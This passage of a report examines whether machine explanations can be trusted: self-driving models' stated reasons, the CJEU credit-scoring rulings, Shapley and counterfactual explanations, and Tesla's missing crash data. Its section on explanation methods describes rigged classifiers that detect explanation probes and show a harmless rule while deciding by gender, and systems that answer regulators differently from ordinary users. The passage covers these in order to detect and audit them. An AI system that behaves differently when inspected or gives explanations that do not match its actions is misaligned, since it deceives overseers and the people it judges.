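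The project did the reverse of the grid experiment by copying readable planners into an opaque network. A company that wanted faithful reasons above all could keep the rule-based planner in control, but it would have to accept that planner's limits.

*XCoT-VLA* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, replaces free text with two to six standard labels, such as "decelerate" or "yield to a hazard", which feed into the component that plans the path. XPeng chose labels mainly because it considers long text too slow to generate and only loosely connected to motion. In lane changes, the sideways error at the end of the path fell from 1.62 to 0.65 metres. But the planning component can also use the camera images directly, so it could still bypass the labels. The labels come from language models that interpret recorded drives after the event, a practice that Gao and colleagues wanted to avoid.

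### Making the reasons control the car

One way to prevent a bypass is to build the car so that information can affect its final decision only through its stated reasons. Researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional took this approach with the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), described in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (*Nature*, September 2026).

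CW-Net translates what happens inside an existing neural planner into concepts people understand. A dashboard might show "Approaching Stopped Vehicle" or "Close to Cyclist" while the car drives. According to Motional's *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, the car's final decision-making system acts only on these concepts, so they are not guesses made afterwards. If that is right, changing a concept should change the driving, whereas edits to written reasons mostly did not.

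A concept's label could still be wrong. If "Close to Cyclist" also responded to traffic cones, the car would slow for a cone, and the dashboard would correctly identify the signal that slowed it, but under a misleading name. Erasing the cone from the images, as Manalu and colleagues erased objects, would reveal the mistake.

This study went further than the others here by putting the system in a real car with human drivers. The team found that the explanations helped drivers understand the car and predict its behaviour, and a driver who can predict a mistake has some chance of preventing it. In the MIT News article *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, Eoin Kenny, one of the researchers, said that real-time information lets people test the system during deployment instead of just wondering why the car stopped.

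The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the project describes CW-Net on its website as a proof of concept, tested in a limited set of scenarios with one type of planner. Drivers also needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display, time that Vasquez did not have in Tempe. A system like this may therefore be more useful for learning a car's habits over many drives than for helping a driver avoid a crash in the last two seconds.

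Engineers can also study a planner's internal features directly, without readable reasons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes a planner whose developers edited images to check what each feature responded to, and altered individual features to confirm that the path changed predictably. The planner's average error was 1.40 metres, compared with 1.48 to 1.50 for three others, so being open to inspection did not make it less accurate.

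### Using the text in a car, an investigation or a court

For someone supervising the car, the text is reasonable evidence that the model has registered an object, but poor evidence of what the car will do about it. A supervisor who reads "yielding to the cyclist" may relax just when she most needs to check the car's speed. The text can also be slow to arrive. In the set-up that Cercola and colleagues used, each round of planning took 2.3 seconds, long enough for a car at 30 mph to travel about 30 metres.

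Software could use the text as an alarm instead. Cercola and colleagues tested this by treating any reason that called for caution as a signal to intervene. Adding the text to a simple hazard detector raised the share of hazards caught from 71% to 87% and false alarms from 11% to 18%. Adding it to a better detector raised the share of hazards caught by less than one percentage point and false alarms by almost 17 points. A company would probably do better to improve the detector.

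Software could also compare the stated manoeuvre with the planned path and warn the supervisor when they disagree. But Alpamayo-1.5 contradicted its stated direction in 84 of 155 scenes, so the supervisor would get so many warnings that they would ignore them. The check would be more useful to the engineers deciding whether to release the model than to the supervisor.

An investigator can get more from the text because she has time to experiment. If the company has kept the images, the car's recent movement, the instruction, the exact version of the model and its random settings, she can reproduce the original path and then change one input at a time. Suppose a car logged "slowing for the pedestrian" and then hit the pedestrian. The investigator erases the pedestrian from the images, and the planned path stays the same. She then restores the pedestrian and lowers the recorded speed, and the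 path becomes much shorter. The plan depended on the car's recorded speed, and the pedestrian named in the logged reason had no effect on it. These reruns give her evidence about this particular crash, where published averages could only have given her grounds for suspicion.

Without the rerun, the sentence might mislead her, because a logged decision to stop followed by a collision looks like a brake failure. Cercola and colleagues show that the planned path may never have included a proper stop, so she should compare the sentence with the path before taking the brakes apart.

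A court could treat the text as a record of the model's output, but not as testimony about why the car moved as it did. A victim's family might use "pedestrian entering the crosswalk" to answer a claim that the car could not have detected her, preferably with a test showing that the words disappear when she is removed from the model's input. The same words would not prove that the software took her into account when it planned the path. The manufacturer could not rely on "yielding to the pedestrian" to show that the car had tried to stop, unless the planned path and the brake records showed it too.

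## A refused phone contract and a secret credit score

An investigator who has a driving model and its recorded inputs can test a stated reason for a decision by changing the inputs and running the model again. Someone refused a phone contract because of a credit score can't do that, and has to rely on an explanation from a company that may prefer not to give one.

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a contract to a woman known in the court papers as CK. The contract would have cost €10 a month, but Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had rated her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated credit assessment. She was a third party to D&B's system because the phone company used the assessment.

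The facts come from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy entitled it to tell her nothing more. It had already given her a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this information was not enough for her to understand how D&B had arrived at the score.

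That decision became final, but D&B still gave CK no further information. She asked the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, to make D&B comply. The city refused on the ground that D&B had already told her enough. CK then challenged the refusal in Vienna's Administrative Court.

That court appointed an expert to determine what D&B had to disclose. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band. So that CK could check this information, D&B would also have to provide a list of the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

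The court had good reason to want a check, because the information D&B had given CK showed that her credit standing was very good, yet the refusal rested on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. In February 2022, the court asked the CJEU what EU law required. The CJEU answered in February 2025, more than five years after CK had won her case against D&B.

### Articles 15 and 22

CK's claim rested on two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies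 on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, give their view and contest the decision.

Article 15 lets people find out what data a company holds about them and how the company uses it. For automated decisions covered by Article 22, the company must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the expected consequences.

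Neither article mentions a right to an explanation. The phrase "to obtain an explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71, part of the law's preamble, which helps courts interpret the articles but creates no rights by itself. Lawyers had therefore disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contained such a right.

### When the score is the decision

Article 22 also seemed to let scoring companies defend themselves easily by saying that they only calculate a number and somebody else makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, used this defence against a woman called OQ after a lender refused her a loan. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) records that SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to list the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its business partners made the decisions.

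If that defence had worked, nobody would have owed OQ an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision and the lender generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU closed this gap in December 2023 by holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score was too low.

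The ruling also made scoring of this kind unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. The CJEU described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they never invoke it. A German rule on scoring might supply an exception, but the German court doubted it was adequate because it covers the use of scores and not their creation.

Whether the ruling applies depends on how much the lender relies on the score. If bank staff seriously considered each application and often overruled the score, Article 22 might not apply, and the applicant might have to turn to Article 86 of the AI Act. This gives a bank some reason to have an employee review the score and make the decision. This review protects applicants only if the employee has the time and authority to disagree with the score.

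### An explanation of what the company actually did

The SCHUFA ruling established that scoring companies can owe an explanation, but not what it must contain. In CK's case, the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and its result. The company must explain concisely and intelligibly "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data.

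The Court started with the word "meaningful", which is translated differently across versions of the GDPR. The equivalent word means "useful" in the Dutch and Portuguese versions, "relevant" in the Romanian, and "important" in the Spanish and Polish. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It then considered the purpose of the information and concluded that people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

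A company can't comply simply by handing over a complex formula or by describing every step of the calculation in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. The formula on the expert's list would not have been enough by itself. A company also can't refuse to explain on the grounds that its system is too complicated.

The phrase "actually applied" comes closer to requiring a faithful explanation than anything else in the laws covered so far. D&B's statement about equal weighting would not meet that standard if the assessment that led to CK being refused a contract had worked differently. The CJEU required D&B to explain any difference the Vienna court established between that assessment and the favourable result D&B had given her.

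The CJEU was less helpful on how CK could tell whether an explanation was true. The Vienna court had asked whether she must be able to verify it, and pointed out that otherwise a company could provide false information. The CJEU replied that another part of Article 15 lets her check that her personal data are correct. It did not say that she must be able to check the account of how D&B used those data. She might therefore never find out if D&B broke the law by giving her a short, clear but false explanation.

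### Who weighs the trade secret

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula could easily qualify. Austrian law went further and, as a rule, denied people access to their data if that access would reveal a business or trade secret.

The CJEU held that a country can't settle the conflict in advance like this. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other customers' data, so the authority or court might see the comparison scores on the expert's list without CK seeing them. The authority's staff have a duty of professional secrecy, which should reassure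 the company. Under the GDPR's preamble, protecting secrets should not leave the person with no information at all.

This means the company that benefits from secrecy no longer makes the first decision about it. But the Court did not say how much weight a secret deserves, so the outcome may vary from one authority to another.

A company sometimes has good reason to keep its scoring formula secret. If it told all applicants how many points they had lost for each factor, a rival could collect enough of these explanations to reconstruct much of the formula. Applicants could also learn to game it. But neither risk justifies failing to tell an applicant about a late payment on her record, because she can't dispute it unless she knows it's there.

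### Proposed changes to Article 22

Articles 15 and 22 have not changed since the ruling, but the Commission proposed a reform on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The part that amends the AI Act is now law, while the part on data protection is still being negotiated.

EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the Commission's text would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The text would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. This would strengthen a phone company's argument that it needed a machine to assess a €10 contract, which would be hard to defend on a strict reading of the current law.

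The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, resisted the first change. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early Council text that appeared to have dropped the new structure. In April, the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) confirmed that the latest compromise kept the prohibition, but the looser test of necessity remained in the preamble. The Council's June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), repeats that test and adds that a company with several equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one.

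A looser test would probably allow more automated decisions, but it would not by itself remove the right to have them explained. Another change, in the June draft, could make that right harder to use by letting companies refuse or charge for access requests if they can show an abusive intention, for example when someone offers to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. A customer who only wants to know why she was refused should not be affected, but a reluctant company could still try to argue that her request was abusive.

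The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position would change how organisations handle "unfounded or excessive" requests, according to the Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Talks can start once Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

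### Dividing a low score among its causes

The Court described what an explanation must achieve but did not prescribe a method. Suppose a scoring company gives its average customer 80 points and requires 55 for a phone contract. An applicant scores 35. She differs from the average customer only in having a low income, a new address and a late payment on her record. Separately, these would lower her score by 10, 5 and 20 points. The combination of the new address and the late payment lowers it by another 10, perhaps because the model rates people who move after missing a payment as especially risky.

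The company can run its model on every combination, keeping the remaining features at their average values.

| What the applicant has in common with the customer scored | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 80 | Accepted |
| Low income | 70 | Accepted |
| New address | 75 | Accepted |
| Late payment | 60 | Accepted |
| Low income and new address | 65 | Accepted |
| Low income and late payment | 50 | Refused |
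| New address and late payment | 45 | Refused |
| All three | 35 | Refused |

The first section calculated Shapley values for two inputs by averaging the effect of each over both possible orders. The general formula does the same for any number of inputs:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i, and n is the number of features. S is a set of features that does not include i, and the sum runs over every such set, including the empty one. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S have the applicant's values. The second bracket is the change in the score when feature i joins S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

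With three features, that share is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when it contains one feature and 1/3 when it contains two. The late payment lowers the score by 20 points when it comes first, by 20 after the low income, by 30 after the new address, and by 30 after both:

φ(late payment) = ⅓(−20) + ⅙(−20) + ⅙(−30) + ⅓(−30) = −25

The same calculation gives −10 for the new address and −10 for the low income. The three values add up to −45, the full difference between 80 and 35.

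The extra 10 points arise only when the new address and the late payment occur together, so neither feature caused them alone. The formula gives each feature half. This is a reasonable convention, and the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies a short list of conditions, such as giving equal contributors equal shares. But nothing in the model determines how much of the 10 points belongs to the address.

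### What would have reversed the refusal

The applicant now knows that the late payment mattered most, but not whether she would have got the contract without it. A counterfactual explanation answers that question. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such explanations partly because a company can give them without revealing how its model works. In simplified form, the company looks for the smallest change to the applicant's data that produces a different decision:

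minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 55

Here x is the applicant's data, x′ is the altered data, f is the scoring model and d measures how far apart x and x′ are.

Without the late payment, she would have scored 65 and been accepted. Changing either of the other two features would not have been enough, since she would have scored 45 with an average income and 50 with a long-standing address. A useful explanation could be as short as "You would have been accepted without the late payment recorded in March." If she made that payment on time, she can ask for a correction under the GDPR and contest the decision.

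The CJEU suggested something similar for CK. It said the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

However, the company would also have accepted the applicant if she had had both an average income and a long-standing address, since the late payment alone leaves a score of 60. If the company had recorded the late payment by mistake, it could give her this second counterfactual and omit the first. The statement would be true, but she would have no reason to look for the mistake.

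### Why the giver's interest matters

The company has a similar choice with feature scores. The next table shows how many points the applicant loses for each feature under five calculations that use the same model and data.

| Calculation | Low income | New address | Late payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the average customer one feature at a time | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Remove one feature at a time from the applicant | 10 | 15 | 30 |
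| Shapley values, compared with the average customer | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Shapley values, compared with customers who recently moved | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Shapley values, compared with customers who paid late | 10 | 15 | 0 |

The last two rows compare her with customers who are average in every other respect. Someone who recently moved also has a new address, like the applicant, so the address can't explain why their scores differ. The company could choose the fourth row if new addresses were common among immigrants and it feared a discrimination claim, or the fifth if the late payment was a mistake, and the numbers would be true in either case.

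*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) concludes that post-hoc methods are unsuitable for meeting legal duties of transparency. An engineer using an explanation to find faults in her own model has every reason to pick revealing settings. A company explaining a refusal may want to avoid a dispute, while the applicant wants grounds for one. Post-hoc methods give the company many choices in how it produces the explanation, and there is usually no agreed correct explanation to compare the result with, so the applicant can't show that the company chose wrongly.

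A dishonest company could go further and rig the model. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers that discriminated but looked harmless when either tool was used to explain them. Both tools test a model on artificial records, many of them odd, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years at the same address. The rigged classifier detects these records and applies a harmless rule to them, but it judges real people by race or gender. The tool then reports the harmless rule. In one test, on German credit data, the classifier decided by gender.

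Work from 2025 suggests that a company wouldn't need anything so elaborate. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues found that ordinary choices in preparing data, such as grouping ages into bands, can change how important a feature appears to be. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma and colleagues used software to search among models that predict about equally well for one whose SHAP values supported a conclusion chosen in advance. An outsider would find either practice hard to distinguish from normal engineering.

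Bordt and colleagues are right that an applicant can't rely on a post-hoc explanation that the company has chosen freely. Their conclusion seems too strong if the law or a regulator fixes the method, the reference group and the number of counterfactuals. The company would then have far fewer explanations to choose from, although it could still manipulate the model.

CK's case also may not have called for a post-hoc method. The expert expected to find a value for each factor and intervals within which that value stayed the same, which sounds like an ordinary points table. If so, D&B's system may have been readable, with secrecy the only obstacle to explaining it.

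### What an authority can check

The strongest reply to Bordt and colleagues is that the applicant doesn't have to judge the explanation alone. The GDPR entitles data protection authorities to all the information they need for their work, and since the ruling in CK's case, a company that claims information is secret must show it to an authority or a court. An authority with access to the model could enter the applicant's data and confirm that the score is 35, then remove the late payment and see whether the score rises to 65. It could also compare several reference groups instead of accepting the one the company chose.

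It could also catch the trick that Slack and colleagues demonstrated, by examining decisions about real people instead of artificial records. If women consistently got lower scores than men with the same income and payment history, the innocent rule shown to the explanation tool would not hide the difference.

The authority must be sure it has the right model. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée et al., 2025) studies companies that change their answers when they know a regulator is asking, while treating other users as before. An authority that can only send questions to the company's server is vulnerable to this. It would do better to obtain a copy of the model and check that the copy reproduces scores customers received before the investigation began. This check resembles the expert's request for a year of comparison scores.

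Cryptography may let customers check an explanation without seeing the model behind it. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) developed *ExpProof*, in which a company commits to one model and then proves that it calculated a LIME explanation correctly from that model. A customer could verify the proof, which reveals nothing about the model's internal values. This would stop a company from inventing an explanation or secretly switching models. But a correctly calculated LIME explanation of a rigged model can still mislead, so somebody would have to check the model as well.

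Access is also of little use if nobody examines the information provided. The City of Vienna accepted that D&B had explained enough, although a court had already found that it had not. In OQ's case, the data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint because nobody had established that SCHUFA was breaking German law. Few people would pursue a scoring company through several courts over a €10 phone contract, and few authorities would hire an expert for such a small case. But scoring companies normally apply the same rule to many people, so a single inspection of the model could help everyone it scores.

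## The missing data from a Tesla crash in Florida

In 2019, a Tesla killed one bystander and injured another in Florida. When the victims' lawyers asked Tesla for the car's record of the crash, the company told them, wrongly, that it didn't have one. CK, by contrast, knew that D&B had the information she wanted, because D&B told her it was secret.

*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pre-trial ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the facts both sides agreed on. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, a two-lane road with little lighting. He had switched on Autopilot, which steers and controls the speed but needs the driver to keep watching the road. Autopilot holds the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and doing 62 mph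 when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car passed a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

Tesla was the provider, McGee was the operator, and Benavides and Angulo were third parties. The best evidence of what the car had done was in a computer that Benavides and Angulo did not own.

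### How the record went missing

*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post investigation by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that right after the crash, the car uploaded a "collision snapshot", a package of data that included what its cameras had detected. Tesla's server confirmed that it had arrived. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do.

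About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where one of Tesla's lawyers had arranged a meeting. A technician copied some data onto a thumb drive and told the investigator the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never powered on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it.

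Benavides's family sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued in 2022. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes what followed. In May 2023 the plaintiffs began asking for the crash data and for an augmented video, which Tesla makes from a snapshot to show what a car's systems detected and planned. Tesla produced footage from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs, but said it had no snapshot. In March 2024 a magistrate judge told Tesla to hand over any augmented video that existed. Two months later, Tesla told the court that it had no more log data.

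The plaintiffs were preparing for trial without the snapshot when they recovered the two computers from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. A hacker advising the plaintiffs, known online as greentheonly, objected strongly because starting the computer could trigger software updates that overwrote the evidence. He worked from a forensic copy instead. In October 2024, he found the data within minutes, along with proof that Tesla had received the snapshot.

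Tesla blamed its index for the missing data. Its system normally files an incoming snapshot under the identification number of the car's Autopilot computer, then splits it into separate files listed under a trip number. Tesla said that it searched for both numbers, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper. Fortune (2025) also reported that Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not deliberately withheld the evidence.

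The plaintiffs alleged a cover-up, citing testimony from Tesla's Autopilot team that someone at the company had probably acted to delete the copy in its central database. In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had deliberately hidden or tried to destroy anything. She did find that it had been negligent, and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and analysing the data.

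A failed index search is a believable mistake, but Tesla's cars normally upload a snapshot after a crash, so Tesla had good reason to search more thoroughly when it found none. Whether or not Tesla was honest, the plaintiffs could disprove its statement only because the police had kept the parts and a hacker knew how to read them. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

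### What the car had detected

The recovered data showed that the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the parked Tahoe and a pedestrian. The car did not brake or warn McGee about any of them. The table lists the main events in order, assuming a constant speed of 62 mph, or about 91 feet per second.

| Distance from the crash | Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 feet | 11 seconds | An attentive driver could have seen the junction |
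| Over 350 feet | 3.8 seconds | The radar detected the Tahoe, according to the plaintiffs |
| 170 feet | 1.9 seconds | The augmented video shows a detected vehicle |
| 150 feet | 1.65 seconds | Autopilot shut itself off and displayed a visual alert |
| 116 feet | 1.3 seconds | The video shows a detected pedestrian |

The difference between 350 and 170 feet matters because McGee needed time to react before braking. If the Tesla could brake as hard as the Volvo in Tempe, it needed about 140 feet to stop. A warning at 170 feet would have given McGee a third of a second to react, which is too little for anyone. A warning at 350 feet would have given him 2.3 seconds, more than the roughly 1.7 seconds Vasquez took to react. The visual alert at 150 feet came too late to be useful, especially since McGee was looking at the floor.

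Both sides used the video at trial, and both of their interpretations fit the evidence. Smith told the jury that Tesla would never have wanted to hide the video, because it showed that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, said it showed that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending.

Tesla (2025) wrote in its post-trial motion that McGee received one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. According to the agreed facts, however, the car alerted him 66 seconds before the impact that cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator, and gave no other alert until Autopilot shut off. If both accounts are right, most of the warnings came more than a minute before the crash, and none was about the Tahoe.

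### Why it did not brake

The snapshot records what the system detected and did, but not why it failed to brake. The evidence is consistent with several explanations.

McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which may have overridden the brakes. The parties agreed that it had overridden the speed limit but disagreed about whether it had also disabled automatic emergency braking. Tesla also argued that the system was designed to brake for obstacles in the car's lane, and the Tahoe was off the road. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the augmented video, which shows the car planning a path straight through the Tahoe. Where a lane ends at a junction, it isn't obvious which obstacles count as being in the lane. McGee believed that the system had malfunctioned. The car did not indicate why Autopilot shut off.

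An investigator could test these explanations the way she would test a driving model's stated reason, by rerunning the software with one input changed. If the car brakes once the accelerator is released, the override caused it not to brake in the crash. If it brakes only when the Tahoe is moved into the lane, the cause was the system's design. This test requires the exact version of the software and a computer that can run it, and Tesla is the party most likely to have both. The plaintiffs' engineering expert, Alan Moore, had the recovered data but never reached a firm opinion that the emergency brakes should have come on.

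The plaintiffs could sue without that answer because much of their case concerned choices Tesla had made long before the crash. A jury can judge those choices without knowing what the software computed in the last two seconds. The owner's manual warned drivers to use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on Card Sound Road. The car monitored him through his hands on the wheel, not with a camera. He had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months, and he often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again. Tesla had recorded all this but had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

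### The verdict and the appeal

Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) reported that on 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% to blame and the driver, McGee, 67%. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $42 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. McGee had already settled separately with the plaintiffs.

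The jury held the driver mainly responsible but still made Tesla pay damages, whereas in Tempe most of the legal blame fell on the person nearest the crash. Tesla argues that the verdict was unjust because no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash and McGee had ignored or overridden every safety feature. It has a point about McGee, who admitted that he would have seen the junction if he had looked up. But the argument about 2019 cars addresses only the complaint about braking, and not the complaint that Tesla let a driver with 23 strikeouts keep using Autopilot on a road where its own manual advised against it.

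The missing data may have affected the size of the award. In its motion, Tesla complains that Bloom ruled the data dispute irrelevant to punitive damages, then let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed Tesla knew its system was defective. Tesla also quotes one of the plaintiffs' experts, Mary Cummings, telling the press that the jury had understood the punitive damages to be for a cover-up. If she is right, the jury awarded part of the $200 million to punish conduct that Bloom had found to be negligent and not deliberate. Tesla's complaint is reasonable, though nobody outside the jury room knows how much weight the jurors gave the missing data.

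Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that nothing Tesla did was reprehensible enough to punish. Business groups also support Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. By Tesla's figures, that would be about $127 million.

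The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict on 9 November (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

### What crash recorders have to keep

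Tesla collected the snapshot for its own purposes, and vehicle law requires much less. Most cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of readings when the car crashes. US rules (Part 563 of the federal vehicle regulations) specify what the recorder must store if a manufacturer fits one. The EU has required recorders in all new cars since July 2024. United Nations Regulation 157 also requires a log in cars that can drive themselves in certain conditions while the driver does something else. It doesn't cover Autopilot, because a driver using Autopilot must keep watching the road.

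The next table compares both kinds of recorder with what an investigator needs to reconstruct and test an automated decision.

| What an investigator needs | US event data recorder | Regulation 157 log |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor inputs, such as camera images | No | No |
| Software version | No | Yes |
| Internal estimates, such as detected objects and predicted paths | No | No |
| The action the system chose | Only its effects, such as speed and braking | Emergency manoeuvres and switching on or off |
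| Alerts to the driver | Only the airbag warning light | Requests to take over |
| Human inputs | Accelerator, brake and seat belt | When the driver overrides the system |

With only an event data recorder, the Florida plaintiffs could have shown that the car was doing 62 mph with the accelerator pressed and the brakes off. That evidence implicates only McGee, and it would not have revealed that the car had detected the Tahoe. In December 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, issued a rule lengthening the recording before a crash from 5 seconds to 20. The longer recording gives a fuller picture of the driver's behaviour but still doesn't include what the software perceived.

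Bystanders also have trouble getting the data. Under a 2015 US law, the data in a car's event data recorder belongs to the owner or lessee, so anyone else generally needs the owner's consent or a court's permission. EU law makes the recordings anonymous and lets national authorities use them only for accident research and analysis. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises Tesla owners to have their insurer put the car on hold after a serious crash until they know what happened. This is good advice for owners, but an injured pedestrian has no such control over the car that hit her.

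Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a fuller recorder in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). They argued that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, continuously storing sensor data and the relevant parts of its internal state. Investigators could then find out how and why a machine caused an accident, which Winfield and Jirotka considered essential for holding anyone responsible.

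Winfield, Jirotka and colleagues have since developed the idea by staging mock robot accidents, with volunteers playing the witnesses. In 2022 they published a draft open standard for recorders in social robots. The IEEE transparency standard discussed in the first section, which Winfield helped to write, includes similar logs in its levels of transparency for accident investigators. No company has to follow either standard, and the recorders that the law requires still leave out most of the data Winfield and Jirotka wanted.

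The Florida case suggests that the proposal for an ethical black box was right about what to record, but that who keeps the record matters just as much. McGee's car already recorded much of what an ethical black box would, apart from the reason Autopilot shut off. The car then sent the record to Tesla, which had the most to lose from it, and marked its own copy for deletion. Flight recorders are useful partly because an independent agency takes charge of them after a crash. A rule that the car must keep its own copy until the police or a court releases it would have saved the plaintiffs more than a year of argument, at very little cost.

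A recorder also can't supply reasons that never existed in readable form. It could log a rule such as "accelerator pressed, braking disabled", which would have settled the main dispute about the brakes. But if a trained neural network had chosen the path, an investigator would still have to rerun the network.

### What courts can do about missing evidence

The Florida plaintiffs made progress through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other. If a company disobeys a discovery order, Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge penalize it by imposing costs, treating a disputed fact as proved, or deciding the whole case against it.

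The plaintiffs asked Bloom to enter judgment against Tesla or, failing that, to treat it as established that Autopilot was defective and unreasonably dangerous. She refused both. Penalties that severe generally require bad faith, harm to the other side's case, and a finding that nothing milder would work. She found no bad faith, and she found no serious harm to the plaintiffs' case because they had obtained the data, mainly through their own efforts, three months before the trial was due to start.

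CleanTechnica (2025) describes another Florida case in which discovery was also slow. In September and November 2023, a judge ordered Tesla to produce documents. Tesla handed over 123,000 pages in July 2025. That October, the judge found that Tesla had wilfully or deliberately disregarded the orders, and granted sanctions.

The EU is about to try a different approach. Its new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. A directive binds governments, so an injured person normally can't use it against a manufacturer until her own country has passed a law. Cars that reached the market earlier stay under the 1985 directive, which left the injured person to prove the defect without any right to see the company's evidence. Most cars on European roads will remain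 under the old rules for years.

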